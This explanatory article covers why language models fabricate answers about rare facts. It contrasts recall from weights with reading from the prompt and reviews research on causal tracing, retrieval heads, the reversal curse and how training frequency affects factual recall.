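# Parametric and contextual knowledge in language models: why fabrication concentrates on rare facts

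## Two places a fact can come from

A language model is a program that continues text by producing words likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to continue a question with an answer. When the question asks for a fact, the answer can come from two places. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its weights alone, the numbers inside it that were set by training. Contextual knowledge is information in the text the model is processing at that moment, such as a loaded document, a search result or the user's message. If the fact is in neither place, the model may abstain by saying it does not know or declining to give a specific answer. It may also fabricate, which means presenting a specific, plausible but false statement as true. Fabrication is commonly called "hallucination".

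Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading openly released model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Each answer looks plausible on its own, so a reader would need to know the true date or compare the attempts to spot the error. Three models also failed to give the correct title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o came closest, with the right university, a title in roughly the right field and a year that was off by one.

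Now suppose the user pastes a page stating Kalai's birthday above the same question. The model can copy the date from the page, which is much easier than producing it from its weights. The page doesn't change the weights, so in a new conversation without it, the model goes back to inventing dates. Systems that search a collection and paste in the passages they find are called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that with one retrieved paragraph, a small model outperformed the far larger GPT-3 on questions about little-viewed subjects.

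### Weights, training and the prompt

Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before a model reads it. The model may therefore receive DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This computation uses the model's weights, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them.

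Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model is trained on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly at each step to make the token that came next more probable. A biography or an obituary leaves only tiny adjustments, mixed in with those from all the other text, and the model keeps no file of its training text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for good answers. Developers often use this stage to reduce fabrication too.

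The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data. A fact that first appeared after that date has left no trace in the weights, so it is an extreme case of a rare fact. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, call such facts the "New Tail".

In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed, and only the content of the context window changes from one question to the next. The context window is the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account at once. It holds the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the part of the answer the model has already written. A pasted page affects only the conversations that contain it.

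Treating the weights as a store of facts is a fairly recent idea. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) had models fill the blank in sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". They found that Google's BERT-large ranked the right birthplace first for 16.1% of people but the right birth date first for only 1.4%. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained models to answer quiz and search questions with no supporting text. They named the task "closed-book question answering", after exams that students must take from memory. In open-book question answering, the model is given supporting text or a way to find it.

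Closed-book and open-book answers can go wrong in different ways. Researchers call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the supplied text and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the world. The invented birthdays are extrinsic errors. As an example of an intrinsic error, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the prompt and has only one D.

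This division is less clear when the model is given a document. If the pasted biography has the wrong date and the model repeats it, the answer matches the page but is false. If the biography has no date and the model supplies one anyway, the page neither contradicts nor supports the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests for this second failure separately, treating it as outside the taxonomy behind its other tests.

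### Why most facts are rare

Einstein's birthday appears many times on the web, while another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues draw this contrast and add that large models seldom make mistakes on frequently repeated facts like Einstein's birthday.

The imbalance arises partly because popular subjects attract more attention. A film that many people have seen gets reviews, lists and articles, which bring it more viewers. The result is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few subjects receive a large share of all mentions and a vast number of subjects divide the rest. Facts are spread far more evenly than the writing about them, since an obscure film has a director, a cast and a release year just as a famous one does.

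Badhe and colleagues describe facts in web text as roughly following Zipf's law or a similar power law. In the simplest version of Zipf's law, the item at rank *r* gets 1/*r* as many mentions as the item at rank 1, so the thousandth most-mentioned person appears a thousandth as often as the first. Among a million people ranked this way, the top thousand would get about half of all mentions.

Real data can be even more lopsided. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) ranked the titles in the film database IMDb by number of user votes and split the list into three groups, each with about a third of the votes. The top group had 767 titles, the middle group had 4,113, and the bottom group had 7,536,482, or 99.94% of the database. The result depends on the measure, though. They had no votes for DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, so they ranked its entities by the amount of recorded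 information, and the bottom group held about 83% of them.

Nobody can directly observe how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, because the same fact can be worded in many ways and many developers do not publish their data. Studies therefore estimate this frequency with proxies, and the meaning of "rare" varies slightly from one proxy to another.

Document counts are the closest measure of how often a fact appears in training data. For a question about Dante's birthplace, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This method overcounts, because a document can mention both names without connecting them. When they read a matching document for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained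 something relevant. However, counts from five separate text collections ranked the questions similarly, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A count from a public collection is therefore a reasonable guide to the count in a private one, at least if the collections were gathered in similar ways.

Corpus frequency, a simpler measure, is how often a name or phrase occurs in the training text. It doesn't show whether a fact's subject and answer appear together, which is a serious limitation for rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, counts of either one alone no longer tracked whether models answered correctly.

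Page views are easy to obtain and require no access to training data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses the monthly views of the Wikipedia page on a question's subject, assuming that people write more about what they read more about. But page views measure the popularity of the subject rather than the particular fact, so even the most obscure detail of a celebrity's life counts as popular. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) also uses page views, comparing facts from the least-viewed fifth of its sampled Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Even its rare facts come from a Wikipedia article, which gives them much more exposure than a single obituary would. Ordinary quiz questions ask about facts that are more common still. Most questions in TriviaQA, a popular collection, concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents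 in the training data.

### Misses and guesses

A model can fabricate an answer only where it fails to give the correct one. Two rates therefore fix how often it fabricates. The miss rate is the share of questions for which the model does not produce the correct answer, and the guess rate is the share of those missed questions on which it gives a wrong answer and does not abstain. Multiplied together, they give the share of all questions that end in a fabrication:

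**fabrication rate = miss rate × guess rate**

A model with an accuracy of 60% has a miss rate of 40%. If its guess rate is 50%, it fabricates on 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of all questions. If its guess rate is 10%, it fabricates on 0.40 × 0.10 = 4%. At the lower guess rate, the model fabricates a fifth as often with the same accuracy.

The same two quantities underlie *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It gives models 6,000 specialist questions, without documents or tools, and instructs them to answer only if confident. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partly correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *a* abstentions, the miss rate is (*p* + *i* + *a*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*). The guess rate, which the benchmark calls the "hallucination rate", is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*). For any model and any set of questions,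 multiplying the two rates gives *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), the share of all questions answered incorrectly.

Separating the factors is useful because published scores often report only one of them, and because papers define "hallucination rate" differently. Sun and colleagues use it for wrong answers as a share of all questions. GPT-4's rate on their test is 20% by that definition, and about 29% as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The table restates some published results using the same definitions.

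| Source | Model and questions | Accuracy | Miss rate | Guess rate | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 61% | 81% | 49% |
| Jackson and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 84% | 26% | 22% |
| OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* | o4-mini | 24% | 76% | 99% | 75% |
| OpenAI | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 78% | 33% | 26% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4, popular entities | 40% | 60% | 39% | 23% |
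| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4, obscure entities | 19% | 81% | 20% | 16% |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 2 (70B), popular entities | 16% | 84% | 36% | 30% |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 2 (70B), obscure entities | 6% | 94% | 41% | 39% |

The two rows from OpenAI are close to a controlled comparison. Both give results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, so it would rank higher on accuracy alone. But it fabricated almost three times as often, because it abstained on only 1% of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%.

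In the rows from Sun and colleagues, both models missed more questions about obscure entities than about popular ones, but the fabrication rate rose only for Llama 2. GPT-4 answered "unsure" so much more often about obscure entities that it fabricated less about them. Both models date from 2023, and the prompt encouraged this answer by telling them to say "unsure" when not confident and including a worked example. Still, the result shows that a higher miss rate on rare facts does not always bring a higher fabrication rate.

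Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, similarly distinguish between giving a model more facts and making it better at recognising which facts it lacks. They argue that most progress on closed-book questions has come from giving models more facts.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for fabrication about rare facts, two about the miss rate and one about the guess rate. Kandpal and colleagues argue from their document-count experiments that a fact found in few documents leaves too little in the weights for the model to state it. Calderon and colleagues reply that the strongest recent models have stored nearly all the facts tested, including rare ones, but often fail to recall a stored fact when asked an ordinary question. Kalai and colleagues address the guess rate, arguing that models go on guessing because the usual scoring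 methods reward a lucky guess and give nothing for "I don't know". They also derive a lower limit on a pretrained model's errors from the share of facts seen only once in training.

A fabrication requires both a miss and a guess, so the argument about scoring is compatible with either account of the misses. The two accounts disagree about storage and access, which may partly reflect the models each group tested. Kandpal and colleagues tested models from 2022 and earlier, while Calderon and colleagues tested a range of models up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

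## How a model recalls a fact from its weights and how it reads one from the prompt

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a network that passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Suppose someone asks such a model "In what city was Dante born?" and it answers in one word. Before the first layer, the model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers learned for that token during training. Each layer then adds another vector to the one at each position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position, here the question mark, into probabilities for the next token. If recall works, "Florence" gets the highest probability.

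A layer makes its additions in two steps. The attention step moves information between positions. At each position, it computes how much weight to give every position up to that point, then adds a weighted mix of the information there. A layer has many attention heads doing this side by side, each with its own weights and therefore its own pattern of what it picks up. The feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. For the vector *x* at one position, layer *n* computes

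**x after layer n = x after layer n − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output**

Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. In "In what city was Dante born", the vector at "Dante" can therefore reflect "In what city was" but not "born". The model can combine the name with the complete question only at a later position, and only attention can carry information there.

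### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, which makes them an obvious place to look for facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each layer works like a memory made of keys and values. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

**FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + f(x · k₃) v₃ + …**

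Every key *k* and value *v* is a vector in the weights. The product *x* · *k* is large when the input vector *x* resembles the key, and in the simplest version *f* replaces negative results with zero. The layer compares its input with all its keys at once and adds up the values of the matching keys, each weighted by how closely its key matches. If a key matches Dante's name, its value could make "Florence" more probable.

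To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers, a key's passages often ended in the same word. Keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the token that followed its key's strongest passage in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

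The memories work in combination, however, rather than as one slot per fact. A typical input activated hundreds of them in every layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single memory in it. The model therefore probably recalls Dante's birthplace from many small contributions, made by weights that also serve other facts.

### From the name to the city

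Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find which of a model's internal vectors matter for a fact. They run a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through the model three times. The clean run gives "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, and the probability of "Seattle" usually collapses. The third run has the same noise, but they put back one clean vector, at one position and one layer. The effect of that vector is

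**indirect effect = P(correct answer, vector restored) − P(correct answer, corrupted)**

Over 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for only the attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve a subject's properties at the end of its name, and that attention later copies them to the final position. They then rewrote a single feed-forward matrix to insert a new key and value, a method called ROME. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

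Causal tracing shows which vectors can restore an answer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how the information travels. In GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, the researchers blocked the final position from attending to chosen words over several neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation, such as "was born in", lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject's name had its effect in later layers, where it lowered the probability by up to 60%. The relation therefore reaches the final position before the information about the subject does.

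They also examined what the name's vector contains by converting it into a ranking of tokens. For Joe Montana, the high-ranking tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off early feed-forward layers at the name reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

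On this account, when a model is asked where Dante was born, early feed-forward layers add associations such as poetry, Italy, exile and Florence to the vector at his name. Meanwhile, attention carries the relation, city of birth, to the final position. In later layers, attention heads at that position use the relation to select Florence from the associations at his name.

In that last step, attention selects the answer from many candidates in the name's vector. In GPT-2, attention put the eventual answer first in at least one layer for 68.2% of questions, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. Just before attention did so, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's vector. For 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights linked the name to the answer, so some facts seem to be stored partly in these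 heads.

The experiments covered only questions that the models answered correctly, so they show how models recall fairly well-known facts. We have to infer what happens inside a model when it fails to recall a rare one.

### What later work confirms and disputes

Newer models follow the same broad order, but the relative roles of attention and feed-forward layers vary. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models relied on early feed-forward layers, as expected. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention had the larger effect. However, cutting those attention layers out of the restored path barely mattered, and only a third test, which set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, again pointed to attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked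 Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found that early attention contributed in Qwen, but only secondarily. In all four models it traced, the main site was early feed-forward layers at the last token of the name. Two of those models don't generate text from left to right, so this finding may hold quite widely.

The transformer design does not require feed-forward layers for recalling facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical construction in which attention alone recalls the right attribute. Training therefore determines where facts are stored, and the location can differ between models.

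Researchers disagree about whether tracing shows where a fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each at several layers. If tracing finds the stored fact, edits should work best at the layers it identifies, but ROME succeeded almost fully at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so a strong edit in one can override what the others add. In their view, tracing shows where information passes during the computation, but not where a change to the weights will take effect.

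Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) add to the doubt with two examples in *KnowledgeDebugger*. Tracing GPT-2 XL on three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris pointed to a different layer each time (16, 12 and 20). They also edited the model so that it gave Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace. Before the edit, a token linked to South Africa first entered the top ten candidates at layer 39. Afterwards, "Germany" was already first at layer 24, so the edit seems to have added a shortcut and left the original path of recall unchanged. These are single cases from a software demonstration, but they agree with Hase and colleagues' much larger test.

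Many recent models split each feed-forward layer into separate networks called experts, only a few of which process any given token, and this further complicates the search. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, found that one of the 128 experts in a Qwen3 layer accounted for about half of that layer's average effect. In Mixtral, the expert they singled out did worse than the others active beside it, and only the active pair together stood out. They caution that such effects do not identify where knowledge is stored.

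The evidence for the sequence of stages is thus stronger than the evidence for where facts are stored. Researchers cannot yet check whether a model has stored a rare fact by inspecting a specific location in its weights. They mostly have to question the model in different ways, which is why explanations for fabrication can differ on what is stored.

### Copying from the page

When a short biography of Dante appears above the question, the model still processes the name as before, but its attention heads can also draw on the biography's vectors.

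Induction heads, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), are attention heads that complete repeated sequences, following the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If the biography contains "Dante Alighieri" and the model later writes "Dante", an induction head gives most weight to the token that followed "Dante" last time and makes "Alighieri" more probable. These heads continue patterns in the current text regardless of how often a pair occurred in training, so they also work on names absent from the training data.

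Researchers can test what such heads contribute by setting their outputs to zero. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) did this while models predicted invented sequences of tokens. Performance dropped to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. In a model with 3 billion, it dropped far but stayed above chance, so that model probably had some other way to learn the sequences. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference.

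Induction heads cannot do the whole job. The biography might call Dante "a son of Florence", with no phrase for an answer to repeat. In Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, the heads of interest find the information a question needs, wherever it stands, and copy it into the answer. To detect these retrieval heads, the researchers hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked about it. They chose sentences that models could not supply from their weights. A head earned credit for a token if it gave that token the most attention at the moment the model wrote it:

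**retrieval score = tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied / all tokens of the hidden sentence**

Across four model families, only about 3–6% of attention heads scored above 0.1. The models already had these heads after pretraining and kept mostly the same ones after further training for chat or longer texts.

One sentence hidden in the text described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. When Wu and colleagues disabled some of the retrieval heads, the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them disabled, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent and reasonable guess that presumably came from the weights but didn't match the text. Disabling about 50 retrieval heads, around 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on this test to below 50%, while disabling random other heads did much less damage.

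The same experiment helps to separate reading from recall. Disabling retrieval heads lowered Mistral-7B's score by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles supplied in the prompt. It made almost no difference on exam and reasoning questions that the model answered directly, without a document or intermediate steps. This suggests that reading and recall depend on partly different components of the model, although the exam and reasoning questions tested reasoning as well as facts.

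The copying score can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or draw an inference from it, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. Newer work still supports the causal role of heads chosen for a task. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found that disabling such heads in Qwen and Gemma models did more damage than disabling equally many heads in the same layers.

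### The two routes compared

Both routes end with attention carrying an answer to the final position, but they differ in most other ways.

| | Recall from the weights | Reading from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures needed | Usually many, preferably in varied wording | One clear statement |
| Precision | Exact for well-learned facts, otherwise liable to drift towards something typical | Can copy a name, date or number token by token |
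| Updating | More training or an edit to the weights, with possible side effects | Replace the text |
| Traceability | No stored link to the documents behind the answer | A passage that a reader can check |
| Flexibility | Often tied to the direction in which training stated the fact | Works in either direction in simple tests |

Updating a model's weights is risky because the same weights store many facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, then trained them further (fine-tuned them) on new people. The fine-tuning quickly corrupted what the models had learned about the original people. Editing the weights directly can also do harm. When Benz and colleagues edited one false fact about China into GPT-2 XL, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold,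 though other single edits caused no such collapse. Putting a corrected page in the prompt carries no comparable risk because it leaves the weights unchanged.

An answer can be only partly traced to its source. Statistical methods can estimate which training documents made a particular output more likely, and researchers have applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights. But the model stores no reference that a user could follow to those documents. A user can directly check a page pasted into the prompt, but its presence doesn't prove that the answer came from it. The weights may favour a different answer from the one on the page, and the model may then give either.

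### The reversal curse

The difference in flexibility is clearest when a question reverses the order of the training text. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". They wrote 30 versions of each sentence, all with the name and description in the same order, and then asked both who Barrington was and who directed the film. To compare training with reading, they also put the sentence in the prompt of a model without this training and asked the reversed question. The results below are for the largest GPT-3 model.

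| Order of the original sentence | Same order, after training | Reversed, after training | Reversed, with the sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

After training on sentences that began with a name, the model was given the rest of the sentence and asked for the name. It gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Larger models, other training settings and additional examples of facts in both orders did not help. When the prompt contained the fact, even the smallest GPT-3 got nearly everything right, although the prompt also included three worked examples, which made the task easier.

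*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison stricter by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the entire set of invented celebrities in its prompt. The model answered nearly all reversed questions correctly. After fine-tuning on the same set, it scored close to zero, although random guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model consistently chose names that had appeared as answers in training, so its score reflects this learned bias as well as a missing association in the reverse direction.

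The key-value account offers a plausible reason for the failure. Pretraining rewards only the prediction of the next token, so "Dante wrote the *Divine Comedy*" strengthens the path from the name to the title but doesn't build one from the title back to the name. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model doesn't need a path already stored in its weights. The question comes after the whole sentence, so attention heads can match the title and retrieve the name that precedes it.

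Some statements don't support the reversed question. Dante was born in Florence, but "Who was born in Florence?" has many correct answers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a failure only when the original statement supports the reversed question, as a statement about who wrote a book does.

The reversal curse is also weaker when the training text includes related facts that support the answer. Lampinen and colleagues wrote linked facts about 110 invented categories of animals and objects, modelled on real ones. After fine-tuning on these facts, Gemini answered reversed questions better than chance, perhaps because it could infer the answers from related statements. It still did better on most of their tests when it read the facts in its prompt. That advantage nearly disappeared when the training text stated only one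 fact about a category and the model had to infer everything that followed from it.

For real people, the evidence is less direct. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name the parent in 79% of the celebrity–parent pairs they tested. When they asked it to name the child in the pairs it knew, it succeeded on only 33%, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often either order appeared in the training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama models without chat training showed the same gap, so privacy training is unlikely to explain all of it.

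The reversal curse is connected to rarity because even a well-known fact can be rare in one direction. There are far more texts about Tom Cruise that mention his mother than texts about his mother that mention him. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because, under Zipf's law, many facts will always appear in too few forms. They train models on text in both its original and reversed order, keeping names intact, which greatly improves answers to reversed questions. Lampinen and colleagues get a similar gain by having a model write out reversals and other inferences from the training text, then adding these to the training data.

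Such remedies may work by supplying the missing entry. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models whose training did overcome the reversal curse. The models succeeded only when training made them predict the name itself, and they still appeared to store the two directions as separate entries. Calderon and colleagues include reversed questions in their benchmark, WikiProfile, which examines whether a model can reach a fact it has stored.

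### Why rarity hurts recall more than reading

In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, small language models first learned which answers were common overall, such as the most frequent birthplaces. Their performance then stalled at the level achievable from these statistics alone. During the stall, the models developed the attention patterns needed for recall, and the stall lasted longer when the data contained more people. The models gradually connected particular people to particular facts only after the stall. Making some people appear more often than others shortened it, but learning about the whole population then slowed because the models took longest to learn about the people who appeared least often.

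The early statistics don't go away when the individual facts arrive. They provide the plausible alternatives against which a weakly learned fact has to compete. Suppose the correct city competes with 20 others that all have the same score, and its own score is higher by *s*. Transformers convert scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the correct city gets

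**P(correct) = eˢ / (eˢ + 20)**

With no advantage, the right city's probability is about 5%. An advantage of 3 raises it to 50%, and an advantage of 6 raises it to 95%. Real scores are never this even, but the example shows why recall can weaken gradually. Repeated statements about Dante build up a large advantage for Florence. A few mentions of an obscure poet may give the right town only a small advantage, so the model can easily produce a typical Italian city instead. With no advantage, it still produces a city. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models made overconfident predictions about people absent from the training data as soon as the models began to learn about individuals. Whether a model also detects that a name is unfamiliar, and can use this to abstain, is a separate question.

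A model can read a fact from the prompt without first building up that fact in its weights. Training must still produce the attention heads that match and copy text, but these develop from the whole body of training text and then work for any name. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an ability to apply new associations from the input without any change to the weights. Copying an unknown notary's birthplace from a parish record is much the same task for these heads as copying Dante's from a biography, provided the record names the town clearly and the heads find the line.

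## The view that rare facts are too thinly stored

Suppose only three documents in a training set of billions give an obscure poet's birthplace. On the storage view, those documents change the weights too little for the model to state the birthplace, however the user words the question. The view holds that this is why models miss facts more often the rarer they are.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

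Kandpal and colleagues provided the original evidence for this view by comparing a model's accuracy on each question with the number of training documents relevant to it. To count those documents, they ran five text collections through an entity linker, a program that recognises names and matches them to database entries, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same poet. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. They linked the quiz questions and accepted answers in the same way, then counted the documents that named both a question's subject and its answer.

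The count is noisy, since only about 60% of the matching documents contained relevant information. The researchers also dropped questions with no matching document, treating them as probable linking errors. The results therefore cover rare facts but not facts missing from the training data.

The largest model in the study was BLOOM-176B, an openly released multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. It saw four worked examples before each question, and its answer had to match an accepted one exactly. On TriviaQA, its accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000. The pattern also appeared in the GPT-Neo models and on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Accuracy also differed by model size. On TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the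 smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure subjects are harder, which would produce the same pattern without any effect of training. They took Natural Questions items that five people had answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and scored each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, perhaps because these tend to ask for simple facts and come from shorter articles. Since people were reading the answers rather than remembering them, the comparison shows only that the rare questions are no harder to understand.

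The GPT-Neo models were much more accurate, especially on rare facts, when given a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer (an oracle document). With this passage, their accuracy fell slightly as the document count rose, as it did for people. The models were also tested with BM25, a realistic search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives uncommon words more weight. Adding its top three paragraphs raised accuracy at every level of rarity and removed the weakness on rare facts, although BM25 was a little less likely to find the right passage for a rare fact.

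To test whether the documents cause the accuracy, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On the rare questions, the two models did about equally badly, because the first model's accuracy was already low. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but this made it only slightly worse overall, so it can hardly explain the large drops.

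This is good evidence that documents make a model more accurate, but weaker evidence about what goes wrong when there are few of them. More documents could help the model store a fact more firmly, but they could also give it more ways to reach the fact, and deleting them would remove both benefits.

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that bigger training sets would help much, because moderate increases, such as fivefold, usually brought small gains and separately gathered collections covered largely the same facts. They also found that the accuracy of the BLOOM models on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that line, they estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters, more than five million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match people or a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction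 gives one quadrillion (10¹⁵) instead, but the analysis supports the larger figure.

### How training writes and overwrites a fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts through training, whereas studies based on document counts compare finished models. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions and the exact order of its training data. They inserted 120 invented passages into this data, including one about the Zorgon–Calidus government of Mars. A third of the passages appeared once, a third ten times in identical wording, and a third ten times in different wordings. Repetitions were 100 training steps apart, and each step processed about 4 million tokens.

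At every step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of a test sentence. Some test sentences were taken directly from the passages, some reworded them, and others required the model to combine several statements. The probability rose quickly each time a passage appeared, then fell as the model trained on other text. Knowledge of a fact could build up only if the fact appeared again before the gain from its last appearance had faded. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two had reached similar levels.

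To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability:

**share retained = (value now − value before the first mention) / (peak after the last mention − value before the first mention)**

This share fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. Take the larger OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, partway through its training. For passages that it had seen in ten wordings and that the test sentences worded differently again, the published slope and endpoint imply approximately

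**share retained after t steps = 1 − 0.23 × log₁₀ t**

About 54% of the gain remains after 100 steps and 31% after 1,000. The gain reaches zero after about 22,000 steps, or about 90 billion tokens.

Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", a maximum gap between mentions of a fact. If the gap is longer, each gain disappears before the next mention, and the model never learns the fact however long training lasts. Suppose a training set of 1.5 trillion tokens mentions a fact in 1,000 evenly spaced documents. The mentions are 1.5 billion tokens apart, and about 40% of the gain from one mention would remain at the next. If only ten documents mention the fact, the mentions are 150 billion tokens apart, and none of the gain would remain.

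The threshold is still a hypothesis. The researchers followed the facts for only about 6 billion tokens after the last mention, and extending the forgetting curves to zero gave thresholds from about 70 billion to over a trillion tokens for the larger model. If forgetting levels off before it is complete, traces of widely spaced mentions could add up over a long training run. The experiment also measured probabilities rather than answers, so it doesn't show how much the probability must rise before a model can state the fact.

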